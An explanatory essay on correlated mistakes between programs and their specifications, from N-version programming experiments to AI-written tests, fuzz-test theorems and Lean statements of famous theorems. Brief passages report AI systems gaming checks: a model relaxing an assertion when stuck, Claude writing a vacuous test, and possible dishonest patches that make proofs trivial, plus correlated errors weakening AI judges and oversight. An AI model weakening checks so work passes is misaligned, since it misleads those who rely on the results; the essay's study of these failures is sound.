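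Other problems on the list may not matter to a user. One program finds the first odd number in an array and reports whether it found one, along with a position. If there is no odd number, the position is meaningless, but the code happens to return the array's length. To pass the two-way test, the researchers added a postcondition requiring that value. An equally useful program that returned a different position in this case would now not meet the specification.

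Only the user's confirmation can therefore catch a shared misunderstanding. In the temperature example, an accurate translation would say that the program returns the largest number in the list. The user would have to notice that the translation doesn't mention 999, which is harder than spotting a false statement. Seeing that [3, 999, 5] gives 999 would probably make the mistake more obvious.

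## When one author writes both sides: experiments on shared mistakes

If someone other than the programmer writes the specification, a wrong program passes only when the specification accepts the same mistake. Engineers have long asked how often two authors make the same mistake. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

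Airbus used a related design in the slat and flap controls of its A310 airliner. Two separately written programs run side by side, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. Checking code against a specification works in much the same way, because it detects disagreements between the two but not mistakes they share.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points and uses fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and each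 program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs with multiple failures.

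About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the program sometimes has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. It can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line. More than one student checked for 0 and forgot 180. The common faults all involved students from both universities, so being taught in the same classroom doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification either, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it.

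Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a "casual programming process" and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered nearly five years after their first publication, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but hadn't tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. This is one side's account, but it cites a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed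 with a method close to UCLA's, that also found that failures weren't independent.

Separate versions still reduced failures, and the two researchers never claimed otherwise. In their data, groups of three programs that decided by majority failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 1.

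### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Write t(x) for the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. If two people work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is t(x) squared. Averaging over all the inputs the programs will meet gives:

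$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = (E[t])^2 + Var(t)$$

E is the average over inputs, and Var(t), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Assuming independence gives only the first term on the right. Since variance is never negative, the true figure is never lower than that prediction.

Suppose t is 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01, so if two programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability 0.0001. But they can fail only on the difficult tenth, where both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is therefore 0.001, ten times what it would be under independence. If the first program fails, the input must be a difficult one, so the second program's chance of failing is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

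Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two figures are equal only if t is the same for practically every input, which is very unlikely for a real program. Their formula also implies that voting makes failure more likely on any input that most authors get wrong. If t is 0.6, for example, a majority of three programs fails with probability 0.648. Voting among models would likewise make failure more likely on a request that most of them misread.

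### Deliberately different methods

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this analysis in 1989 to authors who work in deliberately different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out the result. If method A fails on x with probability t_A(x) and method B with probability t_B(x), then:

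$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. If each method fails with probability 0.1 on its own difficult tenth of the inputs and never fails elsewhere, the covariance depends on how much the two tenths overlap.

| Share of all inputs that are difficult for both | Chance that both fail |
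|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.0005 |
| 1% (what independence predicts) | 0.0001 |
| None | 0 |

So two methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody could justify assuming this for a real project. In Knight and Leveson's data, the correlation between failures was positive.

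The quality of each method also matters. Suppose method B fails with probability 0.2 on every input. B shares no particular weakness with A, but an A program and a B program fail together with probability 0.002, twice the probability for two A programs. By the same reasoning, a weak model could be a worse check on a strong model's work than a second attempt by the strong model.

Writing a specification can be a different method from writing code. A specification for sorting requires the result to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input. A programmer might stop a loop one element too early, but this specification has no loop, so its author can't repeat that mistake there. The benefit is smaller if the specification is in effect another program, like the postcondition Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the circles problem.

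### The same experiment with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment with AI forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the anti-missile specification to five coding agents running a total of 23 models, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

The AI programs were generally better than the students' programs, and 27 of the 48 never failed in a million tests. Still, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language didn't prevent shared failures either.

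Most of the failing programs contained the same geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the one through all three has radius 13. If a model made this mistake in a postcondition, the verifier would accept programs that contained the same mistake.

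Ron and colleagues consider voting worthwhile anyway. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain probably came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because two of their programs shared a fault.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On an average problem, 66% of the pairs of faulty programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On tests of extreme or unusual inputs, the figure was 72%.

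These percentages alone don't show that the models solve problems in similar ways. The chance baseline treats all ordinary tests as equally hard, and when they aren't, Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts more joint failures than that baseline does. Comparing pairs of programs from the same model with pairs from different models is more informative, because both kinds of pair face the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues had programs vote and measured how much of the improvement expected from independent failures appeared.

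| Programs that vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models therefore helped, but less than half as much as independence would have. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. One of the least similar pairs, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 69% with five programs. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS.

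The team also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. On one problem about connecting values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same error. They used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and did not account for how the values were arranged.

### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

If code and specification are wrong on the same input but in different ways, they still disagree, so a check can catch the error. The check's value therefore depends on how often two models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard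 and 60% on the second. Random choice would have given 13% and 33%.

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure and finds that harder questions explain little of it. Some of the trend could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

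Shared mistakes also affect LLM judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, and the judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But forecasting is a poor guide to programming, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

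In code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones had in common. Several attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together. The team didn't test the largest models then available, so it is unclear whether the best current models share more of their few remaining programming errors.

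Even if they do, shared mistakes could become rarer overall. Suppose two models are both wrong on 10% of tasks and make the same mistake in 40% of those cases, so they share a mistake on 4% of tasks. If better models are both wrong on only 2% of tasks but make the same mistake in 60% of those cases, they share a mistake on 1.2%. People may check the models' work less as mistakes become rare, even though a second model will miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

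### Tests that accept a bug as correct

Programmers often ask a model to write tests for existing code. A test needs an expected output, and the easiest way to find one is to work out what the code does. If the code has a bug, the test may then pass only when the bug is present.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, studied this with 318 Java methods from open-source projects, each in a buggy version and a version developers had fixed. Eleven models wrote tests from one version or the other, and the researchers ran the tests on both.

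| Buggy version | Fixed version | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Misses the bug but makes no false demand |
| Passes | Fails | Requires the bug |
| Fails | Passes | Catches the bug |
| Fails | Fails | Expects something that neither version does |

One method compares two pieces of text. Java has several ways to store text, and the method should return "true" whenever the characters are the same. The buggy version returned "false" when comparing two copies of "abc" stored in different ways. A model that read this version wrote a test requiring "false", so it would have failed once somebody fixed the bug.

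Across the study, models that saw buggy code wrote significantly more tests that passed only if the bug was present, and fewer that caught it, than models that saw the fixed code. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) had used a cruder measure, counting every test that passed on the buggy code as misguided. Zhao and colleagues found that most such tests also pass on the fixed code and so do no harm.

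*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports an earlier experiment on small functions in which tests detected 25% of faults in general, but only about 14% when models wrote them from faulty code.

Common measures of test quality don't expose the problem. A test that requires buggy behavior passes when the code has the bug, and it counts toward coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) warns that coverage of buggy code is a poor guide to whether the tests will find the bug. A team that judges its tests by these measures could therefore prefer tests that require its code to stay wrong.

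### Hiding the code from the test writer

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by splitting the work into two steps. A model first reads the code and describes what the method is meant to do, but not how it does it. The model then writes tests from that description alone. In the text example, the model describes the method as comparing contents, so the new test requires "true" and catches the bug.

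This method produced fewer tests that required the buggy behavior and substantially more that caught it. Results improved further when the first step also told the model to look for logical mistakes and missing safety checks. On code without bugs, the method caused about as many false alarms as ordinary prompting, so a team could use it without knowing whether its code has bugs.

Adding the description didn't help much unless the buggy code was left out of the second step. In the 2024 study, too, a correct description didn't cancel the effect of faulty code. The tests that models wrote from a description and faulty code ran 86.5% of the program's lines, compared with 96.8% when the code was correct.

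The obvious weakness of the two-step method is that the description still comes from the buggy code. The description can recover the intended behaviour if a method's name and surroundings make its purpose clear, as with a method called "equals". If the code applies the wrong tax rate, the description will probably either repeat that rate or leave it out.

Writing tests from the user's request avoids this, but the test writer must then work out the correct outputs itself. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined code from five models and found that taking expected outputs from the plain-language request improved fault detection. The tests were still unreliable, and people had to check the expected outputs.

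None of these experiments isolates the effect of having a different model write the tests. But in Zhao and colleagues' study, people wrote the bugs, and the buggy code still misled the models testing it. Faulty code also misled models when Wang and colleagues asked them to write specifications for people's C programs. Using a different author is therefore not enough to prevent shared mistakes if that author can read the code.

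### What a second model can add to a specification

Nobody has yet run Knight and Leveson's experiment on formal specifications, with one group of models writing the code and another writing the postconditions. The evidence from programs and tests supports having a second model write the specification from the original request, without seeing the code. The second model should be about as capable as the first and, if possible, come from a different developer. This setup is most likely to catch slips that only one model makes, such as a forgotten case or a reversed comparison.

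Comparing two specifications can also reveal faults in them. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two separate formal specifications, compared them mathematically, and repaired the faults they found before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, programmers worked from three specifications in different languages, but one person had written all three. Knight and Leveson called that independence "syntactic only", and the same could apply when a model restates its own reading of a request in Dafny and then in Lean.

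A second author is much less useful when the request is ambiguous. Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every repeated number. If the user wants the second and any model chooses the first 90% of the time, two models working separately will both be wrong 81% of the time, and the check will pass. They will disagree 18% of the time, which at least alerts somebody to the ambiguity. The ambiguity would be easier to detect if each reading were equally likely, because the models would disagree half the time and both be wrong only a quarter of the time.

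In the repeat of the anti-missile experiment, the specification didn't make clear which of two angles to compare with a limit. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can give different answers when a program rounds numbers before comparing them. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one angle and the reference program used the other, so the researchers recorded failures. If they had all used the same angle, the ambiguity would have gone unnoticed.

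Knight and Leveson let their students email questions about the requirements, and if a question revealed a general flaw, the researchers sent the answer to everyone. Two models that receive a fixed request and can't ask questions have to guess when the request is unclear, and they may well make the same guess.

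## Taking the specification from existing tests: the Anthropic and Theorem project

Many open-source projects already have tests that their developers wrote to find bugs. Those tests can serve as specifications, so the second author of a specification doesn't have to be another model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project that used tests this way for 123 open-source libraries. (A library is code that other programs call, for example to read a certain type of file.) Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification startup, and Claude wrote the proofs.

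The tests are fuzz tests, short pieces of code that take a string of bytes from a fuzzer and pass it to the library. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Some memory errors don't normally cause a crash because the program reads whatever lies past the end of its data, so OSS-Fuzz compiles the code with extra checks that stop the program when such an error occurs.

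### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned each fuzz test into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, with the extra checks included.
2. Software combines that program with a formal model of the processor and of Linux, and generates a statement that the program never crashes.
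3. Claude tries to prove the statement in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new statement for the patched program.
5. Rocq's kernel checks the finished proof.

Write size(x) for the length of input x, and e for one combination of operating-system responses and memory layout. The statement is then roughly:

$$\text{for every } x, e:\quad size(x) < 64\text{ MB} \Rightarrow \text{the program finishes normally on } x \text{ under } e$$

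The precondition limits the size of the input. The postcondition rules out memory errors and failed assertions, and it also rules out running forever.

The project proved such statements for 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs. Fuzzing would probably have missed some of these bugs, because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of about 18,000 machine instructions, and the proofs total about 180 million lines.

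### Who wrote each part

| Part | Author | What protects against mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz tests | The libraries' developers | People have to judge what the tests cover |
| Formal statements | Software, from the compiled program | People have to trust the software's template |
| Model of the processor and Linux | Theorem | People have to check it against real machines |
| Patches to the libraries | Claude | A penalty for each patch, a log and an audit |
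| Proofs | Claude | Rocq's kernel |

The first three rows belong to the trusted base, along with Rocq itself and the computer it runs on. The compiler that built the library is not part of the trusted base, because the proof is about the finished program. The proof also covers any supporting code built into that program, so it would rule out a fault like the one that *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports in Lean's runtime.

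Claude would find it hard to weaken these statements because it doesn't choose their wording. Software translates them from existing tests, which were written to find crashes. An agent that gets stuck can't relax an assertion the way the model in *LiveFMBench* did.

Claude can still change the program. If it patched a JSON parser to reject every file immediately, the new statement would be easy to prove, but the parser would be useless. The project therefore penalised patches and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. If a proof shows that a patch changes the library's behaviour only on inputs that used to crash it, the patch is probably a real repair. The project also logged and audited every patch.

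Editing a test would have a similar effect, since the test is part of the compiled program. Lim and colleagues describe Claude patching libraries, not tests, but the safeguards they list discourage dishonest changes but don't rule them out. Existing tests make such changes easier to detect, because a reviewer can compare the version in the proof with the one the developers published. Anthropic made the same kind of comparison for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, checking the theorem's statement against the one in Lean's mathematical library.

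The tests are independent of Claude, but not necessarily of the people who wrote the library. A developer who didn't think of a certain use when writing the code may not have tested for it either.

### What the theorems leave out

Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small example library that reads data in pieces. A program can open a stream, read up to a given number of bytes from it, and close it. If the program asks for more bytes than are left, the library should return only what remains. The library mistakenly compares the request with the total size of the stream instead of the number of bytes left.

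The fuzz test opens a stream, asks for 64 bytes once and closes it. No bytes have been used before the first read, so the total equals the remainder and the theorem is true. But if another program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes are left for the second read. The library copies 40 anyway and reads 16 bytes past the end of the data.

To see how much the real tests leave out, the team examined 29 of the 32 subjects with published proofs. On average, a library's fuzz test called 22% of the functions the library offers to other programs. In just over half of the libraries, the figure was below 10%. It was 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for the JSON parser cJSON.

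These percentages probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because they count only functions that appear in the test itself, and one public function can run many others internally. But a test that calls every function may still call them in only one order. The team has its own method to promote, but it also reports that fuzzing the libraries with broader tests exposed new bugs, so the gap matters in practice.

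A program can also give wrong answers without crashing. A JSON parser that read every number as 0 would satisfy the theorem unless its fuzz test checked the result. Some fuzz tests do check results, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and stopping with an error if the data has changed. The proof then covers that property too. But most rules about how software should behave are never written down as checks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs that break such rules rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

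Finally, each theorem is about one compiled program on one kind of machine. Anthropic says that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard C library that the system loads when the program starts. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much this can change the code. A basic function for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version of musl, the C library that Anthropic and Theorem used. The same function takes 316 instructions in glibc, the more common library, in the version for the x86 processor in Leip's project.

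Developers also normally leave the extra memory checks out of released programs because the checks slow the programs down. The proofs are still good evidence about the released software, since a memory error in the source code would usually affect both versions. The proofs don't cover errors that appear only on another processor or when several threads run at once.

Leip's team has started to fill this gap by proving a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. Its theorem assumes one specific processor model and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. The theorem also allows the program to crash while starting up, as long as it does nothing forbidden before crashing.

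With so many conditions, "verified" is a misleading label for a whole library. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes that people name the property they have proved instead of calling software formally verified. He argues that readers could once assume a verified system had a meaningful specification, because verification took so much work that researchers staked their reputations on it. Now that AI has made proofs easy to produce, readers can infer much less from the label alone.

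### Broader tests from AI systems

AI systems can write tests that cover more, but the quality of those tests then becomes a problem. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude read the documentation and code of popular Python packages, work out properties that should hold, and test them on automatically generated inputs. Claude found that a function in NumPy, a widely used mathematics package, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that contains only positive ones. A fuzz test that looks only for crashes would have missed this bug.

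But when the researchers reviewed 50 of the 984 bug reports from Claude Opus 4.1, only 56% described real bugs. In a report they sent to one package's developers, Claude's specification was too strong. It assumed that a function for the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, but the developers replied that other dates were intended because the function can also use the older Julian calendar. In another case, Claude wrote a vacuous test, which passed only because Claude had wrapped all of it in code that catches errors. Claude noticed the problem and removed the wrapper, and the test then exposed a bug. These results are from 2025 models, so current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

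Lim and colleagues want to keep the theorem about crashes but apply it to a broader kind of test, which they call a verification harness. The harness reads the input bytes as a list of instructions, such as "open", "read 40 bytes" and "read 40 bytes" again, and skips any instruction that would misuse the library. A proof about all inputs then covers every sequence of calls that the harness allows. The example library can't have such a proof, because one of those sequences triggers the bug. AI agents wrote harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the harnesses call 89% of the public functions on average.

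The agents also used each library's code and documentation to work out which calls count as misuse. Those rules act as a precondition, so a rule that is too strict hides bugs. If an agent decided that programs may read from a stream only once, the specification would no longer rule out the two-read bug.

The harness printed in the paper for its example library has gaps of this sort. It allows only one open stream at a time, although the paper says elsewhere that real programs may have several. It reads at most 63 bytes at once, so it never makes the 64-byte request in the original fuzz test. It also stores a stream's size in one byte, which limits streams to 255 bytes, while some of the bugs in the Anthropic and Theorem project need tens of megabytes. The harness covers many more sequences of calls than the fuzz test, but fewer sizes.

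People reviewed all 29 harnesses and found that none needed rewriting. The team left out two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 public functions each, because their harnesses would have been too large to review properly. It has published the other harnesses as challenges for anyone to prove. The proofs will be harder than those for fuzz tests, because the library's state can change over any number of calls. For the example library, a prover would have to show that the current position never passes the end of the stream, whatever the program has done before.

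### Standards and existing programs as specifications

Anthropic and Theorem also tried goals beyond the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Like the fuzz tests, the standard is independent of Claude, and it defines much of what a correct program must do. But it is written in English, so somebody had to turn it into a formal statement, which software can't do mechanically. People make mistakes in this kind of work too, as the references in CLEVER show. Reviewers can at least compare the formal version with the published standard line by line.

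Python has no comparable formal standard. For another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for a subset of Python. A proof in Verus shows that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check whether the interpreter also behaves like real Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both it and CPython, the standard interpreter. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850. OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases.

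Such a comparison can catch mistakes that the interpreter and the formal description share. For example, Python rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so −7 divided by 2 gives −4. Rust, the language of the new interpreter, drops the fraction and gives −3. If both the interpreter and the description followed Rust's rule, the proof would succeed, but any random program that divided −7 by 2 and printed the result would reveal the error. Random programs are less likely to reveal a mistake in a rarely used feature. The comparison also treats CPython's own bugs as correct behaviour.

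## Stating a theorem correctly: AI proofs in Lean

In mathematics, the theorem's statement is the specification, and the proof takes the place of the program. Lean can't check whether the statement is the one somebody claims to have proved, just as it can't check whether a program's specification is the intended one. Mathematicians also have no equivalent of the standard Python interpreter, which Anthropic and Theorem could run beside their own to compare the results.

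In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of more than ten million lines. A person has to read only the theorem statement, which can be a single line or can depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

### A false statement and an empty one

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how easily a formal version can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. His example is:

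$$\text{for every } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \Rightarrow a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

Lean compiles this, which means only that the statement is well-formed. But it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example with the opposite fault. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The researchers changed 45 to 51 and gave the false step to Kimina, a model that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. It wrote, in effect:

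$$\text{for every } x \in \mathbb{N}:\quad 3^x = 5 \Rightarrow 3^{x+2} = 51$$

No whole number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so this statement is vacuous, like the "no input" specification for the largest-number program. When the step contained the right answer, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

Both mistakes involve the wrong kind of number, a fault that *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) also describes in benchmarks for AI provers. Nobody can prove the false version of Fermat's theorem, so somebody who tries will probably discover the mistake. But the statement about 51 has a short proof, so a user could easily take the false step for a verified one.

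### Translations that hide mistakes

Cornish and colleagues measured how often AI systems turn a false statement into a provable one when translating it into Lean, which they call "silent correction". They took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, and GPT-5.2 made a small change to each step so that it became false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate AI prover tried to prove each translation and its negation. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translation isn't faithful.

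All four models trained specifically for translation had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of the four at translating true steps, was also the most likely to turn false steps into provable statements. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to write provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections much less often.

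The test detects only mistakes that make a true step false or a false step true. A system that translated every true step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked whether translations keep the full meaning of a theorem. They used 227 statements from university textbooks, and accepted a translation if it compiled and two LLM judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their agent ran on GPT-5.2 and could search Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and read Lean's error messages. It compiled 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. (An earlier version of the study reported 89.5% and 60.5%, the figures that Tolmach and Klaus (2026) cite in *The proof is in the spec*.)

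Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong. So at least 27% of the statements that compiled didn't mean what the textbook meant.

Lean's error messages helped the agent write more statements that compiled, but it also made more of these mistakes. With no tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When it could read the error messages, it wrote 203, and the judges rejected 76. The messages help a model write valid Lean, whether or not the result is faithful.

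One of the confirmed errors shows how hard these mistakes can be to see. The textbook says that if a nonempty set of matrices contains all products and inverses of its members, it also contains the identity matrix. The agent's version looks the same, but it doesn't require the matrices to have inverses. Mathlib assigns an inverse to every matrix, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity matrix, so the Lean statement is false. One of the two LLM judges and one of the three human reviewers gave it full marks.

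Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote translations that GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the time. An AI review of their 54 rejected translations found real errors in only four, and attributed the other rejections to mistakes by the judge or flaws in the textbook statements. Opus 5.5 did part of that review, nobody checked the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the best models probably now misstate few textbook theorems. Research mathematics is harder to state in Lean, because Mathlib may not yet define the objects involved.

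### A statement older than its proof

Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the result on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, but the statement is short. In ordinary notation, the version that Sutherland (2026) prints in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is:

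$$\text{for every complex } s:\quad \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \text{ and } s \neq 1 \;\Rightarrow\; Re(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Mathematicians have long known that the negative even numbers are zeros of the zeta function. The number 1 is a special case because the function is undefined there, but Lean still has to give the function a value at that point.

This statement comes from Mathlib, where people added it years before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. The Mathlib change that introduced it was mainly a proof of two standard facts about the zeta function, and included the hypothesis "just for fun". Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the wider project in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before Alpöge's release. The project included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes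 end in 7. Such results are good evidence that the definitions are correct, because a wrongly defined zeta function probably wouldn't have the expected properties.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that Buzzard had set out nine days earlier:

1. **The statement is correct.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version.
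2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two tools compared the theorem in the release with a separate copy of the statement.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several independently written checkers accepted it.

For the third criterion, the community wrote a "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis with a placeholder where the proof should be. The comparator tool then checked that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, comparator also takes a list of permitted axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. This stops an author from declaring the hard part of a theorem as an axiom and proving only the rest. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

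Sutherland also confirmed that the compiled Mathlib files the proof used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. If someone had changed the library's definition of the zeta function, the theorem would have meant something else with the same wording.

The release also proves versions of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, with statements of its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests these statements by removing one clause at a time and checking what the weaker conditions allow, which a reader can do for about twenty lines but not for thousands. Two of the statements require the real part of s to be strictly greater than 0. They would be false with "at least 0" because some of these functions have zeros where the real part is exactly 0.

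### Lean code for a different theorem

OpenAI announced a much larger set of results on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An internal model had produced 722 papers, and Buzzard counts about 290 that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code stated it, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside a paper's title could easily have assumed so.

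One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a substantial but narrower result. The code is in a folder of challenge files for comparator, so comparator can confirm that OpenAI proved the corollary. It can't report that the corollary is narrower than the paper's claim, because it has no access to that claim.

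Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard said that people still hadn't done all the necessary checks for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

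Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a website of AI-written formalisations, makes this kind of checking easier. It shows statements from papers beside their Lean versions and lists the axioms each one uses. The site also carries a warning that people still need to verify that the two match.

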